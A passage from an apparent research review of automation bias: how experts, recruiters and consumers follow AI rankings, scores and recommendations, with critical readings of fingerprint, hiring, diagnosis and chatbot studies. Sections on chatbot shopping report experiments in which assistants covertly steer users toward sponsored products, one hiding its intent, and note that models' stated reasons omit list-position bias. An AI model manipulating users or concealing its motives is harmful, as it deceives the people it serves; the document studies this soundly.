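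Within a profession, expertise does seem to reduce automation bias. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the least experienced, and Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathologists. On their 0-to-1 scale of reliance, people with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than people with under five, after adjustment for confidence. Experience was not randomly assigned, and people who leave a profession may differ from those who stay, so experience itself may not explain the difference. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who is better at a task has less to gain from advice and is more likely to notice when it is wrong.

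The evidence on stakes is much weaker. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no difference, but the bonus was small and unlikely to be won. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect either. Neither experiment could give mistakes serious consequences, so people may still check more carefully when a patient's health or their own job depends on the answer.

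Time pressure increased reliance on the AI in the pathology experiment. The weight people gave its estimate rose from 0.41 without a time limit to 0.48 with one. People abandoned right answers for wrong ones equally often in both conditions, 19 times out of 280. Rosbach and colleagues argue that these mistakes were more severe under time pressure, because the average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. But with only 19 mistakes in each condition and a wide spread of errors, this increase could be due to chance.

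Differences in measurement may explain as much as differences between people. The table shows what several of the main figures count.

| Study | Participants | When they saw the advice | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | Before deciding | Wrong instructions that people followed | about 65% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Before deciding | Incorrect ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 80% of the inexperienced group's, 55% of the most experienced group's |
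| Rosbach and colleagues | Mostly pathologists | At least two weeks after deciding alone | Right answers abandoned for wrong ones, as a share of all answers | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young adults and cadets | After deciding | Switches to the wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 18% of young adults' trials, 8% of cadets' |

The high figures come from experiments where people saw the advice first, and the low ones from experiments where they had already made a decision. These figures don't show that judging first protects people, because they count different things. The mammogram figures count every wrong answer, whatever its cause, while the figures for people who judged first count only changes of mind and leave out everyone who would have been wrong anyway.

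Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's recommendation before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw a supposed AI's rating before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards. In the last case, the AI's rating contradicted the statements.

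In the last case, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. This is strong evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show whether judging before seeing the advice leads to better final answers. Once the first group had also seen the AI's rating and could revise their answers, only 43.2% were correct. The wrong advice had removed most of their advantage, and the remaining lead of about 6 points could be due to chance. Judging first may work better when an interface gives people more reason to defend their first answer.

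Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating outright. By that measure there was little automation bias, but the advice had a large effect on accuracy, partly because people could move to "medium" without agreeing with the AI. In a second experiment, 260 participants saw clearer evidence and rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When all the statements pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18.1 among people who had not seen the AI's wrong assessment and 28.2 among those who had. An experiment that recorded only a yes or no would count most people who moved 10 points toward a wrong answer as having rejected it.

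## Experts and recruiters choosing from ranked candidates

Many professionals get a ranked list rather than a single recommendation. A fingerprint examiner compares a crime-scene mark with the prints that a database search returns, a recruiter reads applications in the order software ranks them, and a physician may see ten possible diagnoses with the most likely first. The right answer may be lower on the list, and a person can miss it by looking at it less carefully or by settling for something above it.

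### Fingerprint examiners

Police laboratories use an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), software that compares a mark with millions of stored prints. It gives each print a similarity score and lists the closest candidates, highest score first. An examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger as the mark. When a search finds the right print, it is usually at the top of the list, so examiners have much more reason to expect a match there than in tenth place.

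Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a report for the US Department of Justice, tested whether this affects examiners' decisions. They inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, all qualified to testify in court as experts. The examiners did not know they were in a study. This is a rare strength, because people may take less care over a case they know is invented, or more care if they know they are being tested.

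The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched for each in a database of prints from just over 3,000 people. Half the searches produced a list of 10 candidates and half a list of 20. The researchers made five versions of each list. In four, they put the true match at the top, near the top (second of 10 or third of 20), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or at the very bottom. The fifth version had no match. Each examiner got one version for each mark, and different examiners got different versions, so the same pair of prints appeared at different positions.

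This made 3,680 lists (23 × 160) and, at an average of 15 candidates per list, 55,200 comparisons. About half of the lists contained the match. Examiners had to record an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result for every candidate, even if they had already found a match. In web search, position affects choices mainly because people stop before they reach the lower options, and this rule removes that cause. Any remaining position effect would have to come from examiners taking less care over lower candidates or judging them differently.

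The table shows how often examiners failed to identify the true match.

| Place of the true match | Inconclusive, lists of 10 | Excluded, lists of 10 | Inconclusive, lists of 20 | Excluded, lists of 20 | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10.5% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 13.0% | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 13.8% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 15.1% | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 14.5% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 31.3% |
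| Bottom | 9.9% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

Examiners missed 502 of 1,832 matches (27.4%). The miss rate was almost identical at the top and bottom of the list, and the differences between positions were not statistically significant. With roughly 460 matches in each position, the experiment could have failed to detect a gap of five or six percentage points between top and bottom, but it would have detected an effect as large as the one in the Dublin experiment with reversed search results.

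Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was first in the list than when it was anywhere else. This held even for last place, where the recorded time also included submitting the finished list. Dror and Wertheim leave open whether examiners compare lower candidates differently or put less effort into them because they don't expect a match. The first comparison could also take longer because the examiner is studying the mark for the first time.

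Quick comparisons were more likely to end in a miss, and position seemed to matter more when the comparison was quick. Dror and Wertheim fitted a model to the misses that allowed for both. Assuming that its times are in seconds, its coefficients imply the following miss rates:

| Time spent on the true match | Match at the top | Match anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 42% | 55% |
| 1 minute | 34% | 39% |
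| 5 minutes | 24% | 20% |

The two rates cross at a little over two minutes, which is why the overall difference is so small. Dror and Wertheim conclude that the ranking leads examiners to spend less time on lower candidates and therefore to miss more of them. But the examiners chose how long to spend, and they may have excluded some candidates quickly because they saw no resemblance. They also spent less time on matches below the top without missing clearly more of them than of matches at the top, which suggests that shorter looks weren't causing many misses.

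### False identifications near the top

The opposite mistake, identifying a print that came from someone else, is rarer and more dangerous, since it can put an innocent person in prison. Examiners made 49 false identifications in the 55,200 comparisons (0.09%), mostly of candidates in first or second place. In 37 of these, the examiner had reported more than one identification on the same list. Examiners knew that a list could contain only one match, so these may have been slips, such as clicking the wrong button. The other 12 were also mostly of candidates near the top of the list.

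Trust in the ranking could explain this, but so could the similarity of the prints. The researchers varied the position of the true match, but the wrong candidates came from a search that listed the most similar prints first. A wrong candidate in first place therefore probably resembled the mark more than one in ninth place did, and examiners might have picked it wherever it appeared in the list.

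Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some of the false identifications occurred in lists that also contained the true match. They argue that similarity would cause such errors only when the true match was absent. This doesn't follow, because examiners judge each candidate separately, and one who accepts a close lookalike in first place may not yet have seen the true match in fifteenth.

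The most striking cases are also doubtful. In lists of 20 that contained the true match, examiners made four false identifications, all of a candidate ranked above the match. But all four are among the 37 possible slips, where the examiner also identified at least one other print on the same list, which may have been the right one.

Even a very low rate could matter in practice because real systems search tens of millions of prints and will find closer lookalikes than a database of 3,000 can. Dror and Wertheim cite the Madrid train bombing investigation, in which such a search found a remarkably similar print from the wrong man and contributed to a false identification.

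### Changing the scores

In two further experiments, each with new prints and about 55,000 comparisons, the researchers widened the range of scores on some lists so that the top candidates stood out more. This did not significantly change how often examiners missed the true match in either experiment.

In the second experiment, the researchers also shuffled the candidates on some lists but left the scores in descending order, so each print took on the score of its new place. Examiners' odds of missing a match were about 47% higher on the shuffled lists. The true match had usually moved down and lost about half its score, so its place, its score or both could have caused the extra misses. Examiners again made most of their false identifications near the top of the list. Analyzing the shuffled lists separately could have tested whether similarity was responsible, because their top candidates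 were no more similar to the mark than the others, but the analysis pooled them with the unshuffled lists.

The third experiment varied place, order and scores together, and none of them had a clear effect on misses. The place of the true match had affected how long examiners spent on it in the first experiment, but it did not in the third. Examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores. When the researchers searched for the combination of factors that best predicted misses, several effects were the opposite of what they had expected, but patterns found this way are often due to chance.

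Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank influences examiners more than scores do. Their data support a weaker claim, that neither rank nor scores had much effect on whether examiners recognised a true match. A position effect should be smallest under these conditions, because the examiners were trained, had to inspect every candidate, and could compare the evidence directly.

### Face-recognition searches

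Police use face recognition similarly. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, often from a surveillance camera, with a large collection of photographs and returns a list of possible matches. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how the scores on such a list affect people's judgements. In the fingerprint research they cite, examiners more often falsely identified the print at the top of the list, but they were not measurably more likely to identify the true match when it was first. Stewart and Kukucka describe the research as showing that examiners more often identified the top print whether or not it matched.

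In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, 149 American adults saw a picture of an armed robber and three candidates that a program had supposedly found. The first candidate always had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. The researchers randomised the order of the faces. None of the three was the robber, so the right answer was "none of them".

| Score and place | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
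|---|---|---|
| 98, first | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90, second | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84, third | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People thought a face looked more like the robber when it had a higher score and rank. Because score and rank always went together, the experiment can't show which was responsible.

The identifications didn't follow the ratings. Of the 110 people who picked someone, almost equal numbers picked each candidate. With so few people, the true share for the first candidate could be from about 26% to 43%, so a moderate effect is possible, but the experiment detected no effect on the outcome that matters most to a suspect. The more serious problem was that 74% of participants identified an innocent man. Because the experiment had no group without scores, it is unclear whether the scores contributed to these identifications.

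A second task with the same participants had nearly the reverse result. Each candidate came with a randomly assigned piece of personal history instead of a score. The man with convictions for similar crimes got 51% of the identifications, the man who had served in the military got 23%, and the man who was already in prison at the time of the crime got 26%. Similarity ratings differed only slightly. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number does. They also point out that this task showed Black men's faces, the first showed white men's, and most participants were white, so the difference between the tasks may have come from the faces.

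The participants were members of the public who did each task once, and many seem to have paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen. Professional face examiners tend to be more cautious about declaring a match, but many people who run these searches for the police aren't face examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

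An earlier experiment helps explain how a score could change ratings without making anyone look less carefully. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, using a seven-point scale of certainty. Some volunteers saw a label with each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Every pair had the "same" label for some volunteers and the "different" label for others.

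Howard and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity and threshold separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, and the threshold is how much similarity the person requires before calling a pair a match. The labels left sensitivity unchanged but moved the threshold by a full step on the scale. Labels from a computer and from a human had about the same effect, although the volunteers said they trusted computers more.

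These were single labels, but the distinction helps interpret the fingerprint results. If the top place lowered examiners' thresholds, they should have made more false identifications there and also missed fewer true matches. The miss rate at the top was only about two points lower than the average elsewhere, which could easily be chance. This makes it more likely that the false identifications were near the top because the lookalike prints were ranked there.

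### An AI's ranking of job applicants

Recruiters have less to judge by than fingerprint examiners, because there is no single right applicant and they seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) examined how people use an AI's ranking when choosing applicants. Their 93 participants, 90% of them students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they saw a dashboard with ten applicants in an order that an AI had supposedly chosen, and had up to ten minutes to pick and rank the best five. The researchers had put two applicants too high on each list and one too low. Participants could notice these errors only by opening applicants' profiles for details.

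The researchers recorded which applicant's profile each participant viewed most. For 36 participants in the first task and 20 in the second, it was the top-ranked applicant's. If the ranking had made no difference and the applicants had been equally interesting, the number would have been about nine. The applicants in the last three places got little attention.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because everyone saw the same order. The top-ranked applicant may have had an unusual profile that took several visits to understand. Some participants were probably also still learning to use the dashboard when they opened the first profile, which would explain why the figure fell so much in the second task. The figure also measures attention, and someone may study the top applicant closely in order to decide against them.

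In 31 of the 186 selections, participants opened no profiles and relied on the overview page. All of these selections contained errors, which the design made almost inevitable because the overview lacked the information needed to find the mistakes. Among the rest, people who divided their viewing evenly among the applicants made better selections than those who concentrated on a few. They also looked at more information in total, which accounted for part of the difference. However, participants chose how to search, so those who took the task more seriously may have both searched more evenly and chosen better.

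### Hiring recommendations with a racial bias

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger hiring experiment, with 1,526 decisions by 528 Americans who were recruited online and had mostly done little or no hiring. The AI marked candidates as recommended but did not rank them, so the results are evidence about recommendation marks rather than rank order.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. They added a fifth, plainly unqualified candidate to disguise the purpose of the study and catch inattentive participants, and discarded decisions that chose him.

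Each participant made one decision without recommendations, then three with them. In one of the three, the AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. In another, it was severely biased and recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. In the third, the bias was moderate. Wilson and colleagues set its size by having real language models screen the résumés and measuring how often they preferred white candidates, which was about three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw this bias, and others saw an equally strong bias toward non-white candidates.

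The table shows how often people chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate, as opposed to the reverse.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
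| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference for either group without biased recommendations, but when the AI favored one group, they largely reproduced its bias, whichever group that was. The effect is large, and the comparison is sound because the balanced recommendations rule out the possibility that people just chose differently after the first round.

Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so in effect they decided which one to leave out. When the AI recommended both white candidates, 90% of participants kept both and dropped one of the others. The white candidates' share of interview places therefore rose from 50% to about 63%, not to 90%, and could not have gone above 67%. That is still serious discrimination if a company does it with every vacancy.

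The four candidates were also about equally good, so participants could reasonably use the AI's recommendation to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake on merit. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's study, participants saw unequal scores for equally qualified applicants and corrected part of the unfair gap. The American experiment does not show how far people would follow a biased AI when another candidate was clearly better.

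In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson sums up the result: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The idea that people resist obvious bias comes from comparing their choices with the AI's. When the AI was moderately biased, people favoured white candidates about as often as it did, but when it was severely biased, they favoured white candidates 90% of the time, compared with 100% for the AI.

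But people could produce a similar pattern without paying attention to how obvious the bias was. Suppose they follow the AI 81% of the time and otherwise choose at random. For high-status jobs, they would favour white candidates about 90% of the time if the AI always did, and about 69% of the time if the AI did so in 74% of cases. The actual figure in the second case was 75%, so people may have resisted severe bias slightly more, but random choices could account for most of the gap between 90% and 100%.

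Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were much less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Hiring experience did not noticeably change the results, but probably few professional recruiters took part.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and software has produced such lists for decades. The best test of a position effect would be to show physicians the same diagnoses in different orders. None of the following experiments did this, but several show how a list affects physicians' thinking, and one varied the order of something other than diagnoses.

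In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians in Japan 16 written cases, with two minutes for each. Half of the physicians also saw an AI's ten most likely diagnoses for each case. All 22 wrote down up to three diagnoses of their own per case, and the researchers counted how many were on the AI's list.

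| Physicians' own diagnoses | Matched the AI's list when they saw it | Matched when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Second | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Third | 61.7% | 43.1% |
| All | 70.2% | 55.1% |

More than half of the diagnoses matched the list even among physicians who had never seen it, so the list's effect is the difference between the two groups, about 15 points. The effect was smallest for the physicians' leading diagnosis, which would make sense if they used the list mainly to fill the remaining spaces.

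The AI's list left out the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. In those cases, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list were on it, again about 15 points more than in the other group. Most interns said they had looked at the list straight after reading the case, while most of the more senior physicians said they had thought of their own diagnoses first. The list had less effect on the most senior group. The comparisons by seniority include only a few people, and the analysis treated the 975 diagnoses as independent although they came from only 22 physicians, so even the overall 15-point difference is less certain than it appears.

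Lists can also make experts more accurate. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 family doctors each diagnosed nine simulated patients. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking questions were right about 6 percentage points more often than those who saw none. Doctors who saw suggestions only after giving a diagnosis did not improve significantly, though the trial doesn't clearly show that early suggestions were better than late ones. Early advice did harm in the Spanish experiment on criminal cases, where the advice was wrong. A list of possibilities may be safer than a single verdict because the doctor still has to choose.

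The contents of the list clearly matter. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports that participants' own lists included the correct diagnosis 89% of the time if they had seen a checklist containing it, and 66% if they had seen one without it. Participants who were only prompted to think of alternatives included it 69% of the time. An incomplete checklist did little measurable harm in this experiment, unlike the AI's list in Japan. A list may also not help at all. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, physicians who saw a language model's differential diagnosis were 2.5 points more accurate than those who saw nothing, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

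Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) examined list order more directly in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed*. Seventy hospital residents each diagnosed four difficult cases, used the program Quick Medical Reference, and then revised their answers. The researchers recorded where the correct diagnosis appeared on each resident's last screen and found that changes in the residents' answers were related to whether it was among the first ten.

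However, the residents decided what to enter into the program, and those already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to see it displayed prominently. A high rank was therefore partly a result of good thinking, though it may also have contributed to it. The residents also tended to stick to their first ideas, which limited how much the program could influence them.

A survey of Italian physicians, *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, has a similar problem because the first of ChatGPT's three diagnoses was also the correct one. Physicians agreed with it most, giving it an average rating of 4.07. They gave the third diagnosis 2.57 and the second only 1.82, so they weren't simply following the order.

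Only one medical experiment here randomised an order, which was the order of the buttons for responding to an AI. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, asked physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Physicians gave up to three diagnoses, then saw an AI's suggestion if it differed from theirs. They could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. Half of the physicians saw the three buttons in that order, and the other half saw them in reverse.

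When the button for making the suggestion the leading diagnosis was moved from the top to the bottom, physicians used it 9 percentage points less often. Instead, they added the suggestion to their list more often, and they ignored it about as often as before. The shift is hard to explain by sensible trust in a ranking, because the order of the buttons carried no information about the patient, or by the effort of searching, because there were only three buttons.

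In this case the position effect made physicians more accurate because it nudged them toward the answers of an AI that was right more often than they were. The AI was right 47% of the time in one version and 84% in another, while dermatologists working alone had the right leading diagnosis 27% of the time and primary-care physicians about 13%. With the button at the bottom, the leading diagnosis was correct 12 percentage points less often for dermatologists and 7 points less often for primary-care physicians. That drop is about as large as the shift in choices. If the button's position caused all of it, nearly every affected suggestion must have been correct, so chance differences between the groups may have contributed.

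When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians switched to it from a correct leading diagnosis in fewer than 2% of cases. However, most of them did not have a correct leading diagnosis to begin with. Among those who did, the rate could have been as high as 7% for dermatologists and 15% for primary-care physicians, assuming they were as accurate on these images as on the others. Even these rates are far below the error rates in the mammogram experiment, although those counted every wrong answer, not just switches from a right one.

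## Experiments with AI assistants that propose options

A traveller who asks a chatbot for a hotel usually gets a few suggestions instead of a page of fifty. The chatbot gives a reason for each and often calls one the best, which acts as a recommendation mark. A shorter list takes less effort to read, so a hotel low on the list should lose less attention than it would on a results page. But the traveller can't scroll down to find a hotel that the chatbot left out. The reasons give the traveller more information than an order or a score, though they may omit facts that favour the other hotels.

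People look at the products that assistants name. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to the same people's visits to twenty large online shops. On 44% of the days when someone opened a product page at a shop after an assistant had named a specific product there, they viewed a product from the assistant's answer. The figure was 1.5% when the researchers substituted an answer that someone else had received to a similar request. Naming several products instead of one made no detectable difference.

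But only about 2% of answers were followed by a visit to the named product within a day, and those who reached the shop tended to browse slightly more than usual. The researchers work for a marketing-analytics firm and could see visits but not purchases. They did not control what the assistants recommended, so some people might have visited the product anyway.

### Secretly promoted books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers later found that they couldn't deliver e-books and paid its price in cash instead. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored" and promoted them, without telling most participants. Because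 the sponsored books were selected at random, they were as good as the others on average, and people would have picked one about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect.

One group used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with the two sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that retrieved five books per search and showed them in a swipeable carousel with the sponsored book in front. The chatbot described all the books neutrally to one of these groups, but for the other three it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of those three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, while for another, the chatbot was told to hide its intent.

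| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| First in chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| First in chat, with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with concealed intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

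Placing sponsored books at the top of the search results had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. When sponsored books came first in the carousel, people chose them slightly more often than chance, but not measurably more often than in search. Adding persuasion in the same carousel raised the share who chose them by another 34 percentage points. If 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, the promotion won over about half of the rest. The results did not differ significantly among the five language models that ran the chatbot, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

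The chatbots praised sponsored books far more than others and often tied them to the reader's tastes. They added warnings about the other books or described them in a bland phrase. This treatment of the other books predicted people's choices better than praise did, but the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation in praise to study. The chatbots also adapted their tactics to each conversation, so the tactics associated with people choosing sponsored books did not necessarily cause those choices.

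It is unclear how much of this is automation bias. Participants responded to the chatbot's reasons, as the voters in Epstein and Robertson's experiments responded to the articles they read. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, so they had little chance to check the chatbot's claims. The sponsored book was no worse than the others on average, so the 61.2% figure doesn't show how many people would accept a clearly inferior one.

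The stakes were also low. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1. In each group, 30% to 39% kept the book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created real conviction, because people who received the sales pitch kept their books at least as often as the others. But most people in every group took the dollar, so they can't have cared much which book they had. Someone choosing a holiday hotel has more reason to resist a sales pitch.

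The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose between the book and the dollar again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points from roughly 38%, so about one in eight of those who had kept it changed their minds. In the neutral chat group, where the promotion had influenced few choices, the share also fell, by 3.2 points. Some people were probably reacting to learning that the chatbot had been biased, rather than deciding that it had led them to a bad book.

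### Why placement did so little

In the Dublin search experiment, the least relevant result got far more clicks at the top of the list than at the bottom. Placement had no comparable effect on which books people chose. The carousel may explain this, since it let people see all five books in a few swipes, but the effect was no larger on the book experiment's search page, which had no carousel.

Another possibility is that regular readers may know what they like and be able to judge a novel from a short description. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) fits this idea. Participants chose films, books or podcasts listed either in random order or in an order produced by ChatGPT, and the order did not significantly affect how unusual or varied their choices were. However, people could favour the first few items without choosing anything more popular or less varied, so this isn't a direct test of the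 position effect. The e-book readers' tastes also can't have been very firm, since the chatbot persuaded so many of them to choose a randomly selected book.

The promotion also moved books up only a few places. In the carousel, a sponsored book would have been third of five on average without promotion, so it moved up two places. On the search page, it moved up about four, from an average position of 5.5 to 1.5. The Dublin researchers moved the worst result up nine places. The data are also compatible with a small effect of placement, since the 95% confidence interval for the search group runs from 18.3% to 26.5%.

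Trust in the order may matter more than any of these. The searchers in Dublin thought they were using Google, whereas the e-book shop was new to its customers. Fong and colleagues found no sign that people carry their trust in rankings over to an unfamiliar list. The most likely explanation is that participants could easily compare the few books and had no reason to treat first place as evidence of quality, while the chatbot gave them reasons to prefer one. Salvi and colleagues couldn't test this because they did not vary the length of the list or people's experience with the shop.

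### What people notice

To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They scored detection accuracy as the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who noticed no bias. In the open persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but the books they named were sponsored about 80% of the time, so the main problem was that most people didn't notice any bias. In the groups with placement alone, the few people who reported bias named sponsored books about as often as they would have by guessing.

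Labels and a warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may help moderately or not at all. Detection accuracy was only 35.1% even with the labels shown. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have decided that openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias.

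When the chatbot concealed its intent, it was less persuasive and harder to detect. People still chose sponsored books about twice as often as expected by chance, while detection accuracy fell by almost half compared with open persuasion. The label and concealed-intent groups took part about two weeks after the others, so differences between participants could have contributed to these results. The 20-point effect of concealment is probably too large for such differences to explain, but the small effect of the labels is less certain.

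In an earlier experiment, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 steer people toward one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had steered them the other way. The paper is titled *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, but 61% of participants noticed the steering. It is easier to see which product a chatbot favours when there are only two, and some people may expect any shopping assistant to be selling something. The steering worked better on people who hadn't noticed it, but it still had a significant effect on those who had.

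### Chat compared with filters

A chatbot can also narrow a person's choices without promoting anything. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend among about 4,000 on Ticketmaster, a ticket-selling site. One group used a search box and menus for the date and type of event, another used a chatbot, and a third had both. The chatbot searched the same catalogue and listed up to ten events per page below a short summary. Participants stated how much cash they would accept in place of a ticket, and one in 20 received the ticket or the cash depending on their answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

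| Average or share | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Types of event searched (out of 3) | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |

Chat alone did worst, although the difference between chat and filters in the value of the chosen event could be due to chance. The harm was concentrated among the 35% of participants who had no particular event in mind. Allu and Kagan estimate that chat users in this group valued their event about $16 less than people with filters did, and $21 less than people with both chat and filters. People looking for a specific artist, team or venue did about as well with chat as with the other interfaces.

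Allu and Kagan attribute chat users' larger share of choices from the first ten events to "prompting fatigue". Chat users spent 37% of their session writing requests and waiting for answers, compared with under 3% for people with filters, so they may have had less patience for reading. But the filter page sorted events by date, while the chatbot sorted them by how closely they matched the request. The chatbot's first ten events should therefore have suited the user better, which would lead even a careful reader to choose from them more often. The chat lists may also have been shorter, since the system dropped events that matched poorly.

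People who chose from further down valued their event about $4 more. The gap was clear only among those with vague requests, such as "something fun this weekend", for which a close match in wording is a poor guide to how much someone will enjoy an event. The gap may mean that others stopped too early, but people who read further may also have been keener to go out. Allu and Kagan acknowledge that some people may have stopped because nothing lower down was better. The 14-point difference between chat and filters is therefore weak evidence of a position effect.

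The evidence that chat narrowed people's searches is stronger, because the researchers assigned the interfaces at random. Chat users rarely looked at more than one type of event, and they searched for things outside the catalogue about twice as often as people with filters. A menu shows someone looking for concerts that there is also theatre. Without a menu, people can miss whole categories, which resembles an omission error.

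Newer models did not improve the results, but the same retrieval system supplied the events for all three models in the experiment, and the models only wrote the accompanying text. A chatbot that asked better questions or searched more widely might have done better. The e-book readers were more satisfied with chat than with search, so the disadvantage doesn't apply to every chatbot.

This chatbot could recommend only events that existed. But Allu and Kagan also describe a shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, built around an item that the model reliably got wrong. Users accepted its answer even when it was incorrect, which is a commission error.

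### Position effects inside language models

An assistant usually works from a list too, such as web search results. If the order of that list affects its answer, the assistant may recommend a hotel partly because it was listed first. A traveller who sees only the recommendation has no way of knowing this, so they can't allow for the order as they could if they saw the list.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve language models about 3,000 times each which of five invented hotels to book, randomising the hotels' order, prices, guest ratings and other details. On average, the models chose the second hotel listed 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, the third 2.4 points less often, the fourth 3.6 and the fifth 3.7. The first hotel got about 22% of recommendations and the last just under 19%. Guest ratings had a much larger effect, with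 a rise from 3.9 to 4.7 adding about 32 points. Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as a price cut of $12 a night.

But this average doesn't describe individual models well, and a traveller's exposure to the bias depends mainly on which assistant they use. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, while most of the others were nearly neutral. That one model would account for about 2.2 points of the average first-place advantage of 2.9, and the other eleven would average less than one point.

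The models' explanations would not reveal the effect of list order. Baig and colleagues asked the models for a reason with each choice, and each model mentioned the hotel's place in the list in at most 0.7% of its reasons. Someone who got the Alder because it came first would instead read about its rating or price.

Position affects a model's choice more when the model has little other basis for choosing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of similar products, some with an added sales phrase such as "A popular choice." It picked the first product 56.3% of the time overall and about 65% when the phrase had little effect on its choice. With no phrase and equal prices, all the models they tested picked the first product nearly every time.

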